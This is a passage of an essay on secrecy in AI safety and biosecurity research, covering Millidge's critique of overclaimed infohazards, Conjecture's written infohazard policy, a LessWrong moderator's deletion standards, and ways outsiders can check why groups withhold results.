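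When a small research community keeps its reasoning secret, outsiders find its advice harder to assess. At $500 each, powered respirators for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion, not including storage. They last around five years, so replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year. To justify this, advocates would have to explain what sort of pandemic they fear and why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough. If they won't, a government has to either trust them without seeing their reasons or refuse to buy the respirators.

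One grantmaker in the field sympathized with the complaint but thought secrecy about dangerous information was only part of the problem. Organizations also fail to explain themselves because writing takes time and they worry about publicity and upsetting potential donors. She thought these obstacles would be easier to overcome. Critics suggested a written guide to what is hazardous and a person newcomers could contact with questions. Either would help people learn the rules, but they would still need a way to challenge them.

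### Millidge's critique

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepted the case for secrecy when he entered the alignment field but had largely changed his mind by 2023. He still thinks someone who discovers how to train AI systems 100 times faster should generally keep it secret. But he believes alignment researchers call far too many ideas hazardous, because secrecy prevents anyone from showing them that they are wrong.

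Most clever ideas in machine learning fail when someone tries them on a large system. A researcher who thinks her idea is dangerous has little reason to test it, or to spend days checking whether someone else has already tried it. With ten untested ideas, she may believe she is keeping ten dangerous secrets, but if one idea in 50 works, the chance that none of hers does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Finding no earlier paper on an idea doesn't prove that it is new, since researchers rarely manage to publish their failures.

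Millidge reports that people often told him about supposedly dangerous ideas that had been published years earlier, with mixed results. He gives no names or numbers, and he could judge only the ideas people were willing to share. People with better ideas may have kept them secret. His experience is good evidence that false alarms happen, but weaker evidence that most secret ideas are false alarms.

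He also thinks that people gain status by claiming to have a dangerous idea, because it makes them seem brilliant and responsible. They run little risk of embarrassment, since nobody sees the idea fail. A dishonest leader can use the same claim to gain power. The leader can justify an order with reasons he says are too dangerous to share, stop employees from discussing his behaviour with each other, or threaten to dismiss a whistleblower for leaking.

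One possible remedy is to have a small group of trusted experts review secret ideas. Millidge expects that these experts would have too much to read and couldn't replace the many unknown people who contribute to a science. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries. If physicists had circulated their work only among professors at a few elite universities, he would have had nothing to build on.

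Millidge would accept that an AI idea is hazardous only if there is strong evidence for all four of these conditions:

1. It advances what AI can do by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at a large scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers don't already know about it.
4. It has no value for safety research.

These conditions would prevent many false alarms, but they also carry risks. Under the second, a researcher has to develop a dangerous idea, or let others develop it, before she has grounds for secrecy. That may be reasonable for AI methods, since most of them fail, but it would be a terrible rule for viruses. The fourth condition would rule out secrecy for an idea that helps safety a little but makes AI much more dangerous. Millidge proposed it for AI research, where he thinks safety researchers need to share ideas faster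 than they do.

### Conjecture's written policy

The AI company Conjecture tried to make secrecy more orderly by writing down who makes decisions about it. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in 2022, explains why the company doesn't tell every employee everything. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and people leak independently, the chance that all 30 keep them is only 21%. With a 99% chance each, it is 74%. Sharing a secret with just five people would raise the 21% to 77%.

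The policy has three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Who can make it less secret |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Every project member and the "infohazard coordinator" must agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture or another alignment organization | Every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

Making a project secret is much easier. Any employee can ask the coordinator to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. To make an existing project secret, an employee must persuade the coordinator and usually the project's leader.

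Conjecture limited the policy to information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. It explicitly excluded information that would only harm the company's reputation, so a manager couldn't use the policy to hide an embarrassing mistake. It also asked employees to practice meta-honesty by admitting, if asked directly, that the company had a policy of hiding things. Employees could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, whereas the rule Taylor described at MIRI was meant to prevent them from saying so.

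The policy still favours secrecy in several ways. Any member of a private project can veto publication, so one mistaken objection can keep harmless work private, the reverse of the usual unilateralist's curse. Conjecture also told employees to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, which reduces leaks but leaves less evidence for anyone checking a decision later. The coordinator, one of the company's leaders, decided whether an employee had leaked something on purpose, which meant dismissal. If the coordinator was the suspect, a colleague would decide.

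When Conjecture published the policy, it was still trying out the rules and hadn't confirmed its list of outside advisers. The document is therefore evidence of what one company thought it needed, but it doesn't show whether the policy worked.

### What a forum should delete

Forum moderators have to decide what other people may post, and they can remove a post but cannot keep its contents secret. In March 2020 someone asked Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, to delete a post that criticized the CDC's response to the coronavirus. He refused and explained why in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* (Pace, 2020).

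Pace said he would remove a post containing even a rough design for a pathogen that could kill 1% of the world's population. He would move it back to the author's drafts, discuss it with them and suggest experts to consult. He believed biosecurity specialists also agreed on suppressing details of weaknesses that an enemy could currently exploit, but he knew of no other kind of information they agreed on.

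He thought criticism of a public agency was very different, because readers needed to know how far they could rely on the CDC, and officials were more likely to fix its problems during a crisis than ten years later. He accepted that people might die if they lost trust in the agency and then ignored good advice. He argued that early critics of charities had taken a similar risk, because donors might have given less, but their criticism directed money to charities that saved many more lives. He also cited Bostrom's warning about norm hazards.

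Pace set a very high standard for deletion, which makes it hard to use safety as an excuse to silence critics. But some cases fall between a deadly pathogen and a complaint about an agency. He first wrote that he would remove advice on how to escape quarantine, but later added that he was no longer sure, because some people who gave such advice were protesting the government.

Pace also counted arguments with false conclusions as infohazards, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information. The difference mattered because one commenter objected that the post contained factual errors and that it advised people who knew little about the disease not to listen to the CDC. Moderators can ask an author to correct errors without calling the post an infohazard.

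Another commenter raised the opposite problem, of officials who mislead the public for its own good. In this commenter's view, health authorities told people that masks wouldn't help when they could have asked them to leave masks for medical workers. The honest request would have served the same purpose, and people could have believed later advice to wear masks without concluding that the authorities had lied earlier.

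### The same silence for different reasons

When a group doesn't publish something, outsiders usually can't see why. A company may keep a new method secret because it fears that terrorists will use it or that competitors will. It may have both fears, and its managers may not know which one led to the decision.

This problem matters more as safety research moves into companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do this research instead of universities. Millidge wrote in 2023 that, until recently, most industrial laboratories had apparently rewarded researchers for publishing. If a company finds a method that makes a model both safer and more useful, it has a commercial reason to keep the method from rivals. Similarly, when OpenAI lets only selected testers use its model's strongest cyber abilities, it may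 both reduce misuse and keep control of a valuable product.

Suppose a company withholds 32 results, two because they are dangerous and 30 because they would help a competitor. If it says it withheld them all for safety, that explanation is true of only two, and outsiders can't tell which. They may then stop believing the company about the two dangerous results.

How a company treats its rivals may be better evidence of why it keeps secrets than its own explanation. If it is worried mainly about misuse, it has reason to warn a rival's safety team about a dangerous method, so that the rival doesn't publish it by accident, whereas a company protecting its lead would prefer to tell the rival nothing. This test isn't perfect, since a company worried about misuse may also say nothing if it honestly thinks its rival is careless. Conjecture expected to share some secret projects with other organizations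 and planned for each organization's coordinator to have access.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can also examine how a group makes its decisions, even if they can't see what it is hiding. The table compares MIRI's 2018 announcement with Conjecture's policy on four features that help reveal a group's motives.

| Feature | What it helps outsiders check | MIRI | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
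| Written rules | Whether the group applies the same standard when secrecy doesn't benefit it | A public default, with few criteria for exceptions | Published levels and procedures |
| Named reviewers | Whether the people deciding have something to gain | None in the announcement | A named coordinator and successors, but no confirmed outsiders |
| Expiry dates | Whether secrecy continues only because nobody reconsiders it | None | None, although the company reviews its policy and access lists every quarter |
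| Recorded reasons | Whether the danger was real | General reasons for the policy | A record of who knows each secret, but no requirement to record why |

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee procedure that would provide all four, because members from outside the study would sign a record of the danger and set a date for reviewing it. A group can still record a false danger to protect a commercial secret, so reviewers have to see the hidden material, and they shouldn't work for the group or depend on it for money.

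A record of why something was kept secret is especially useful once the secret is no longer dangerous. If a company said that a method would double the speed of training, and other researchers later find that it has no effect, they can trust the company's next warning less. This would provide some of the feedback that Millidge thinks is missing.

A group that doesn't want to reveal even its reasons can publish a hash of its reasons and result, then release the reasons and result themselves when the danger has passed. MIRI could have done this in 2018. After giving up on the research, it could have opened the files it judged harmless so that outsiders could see what it had been afraid to publish.
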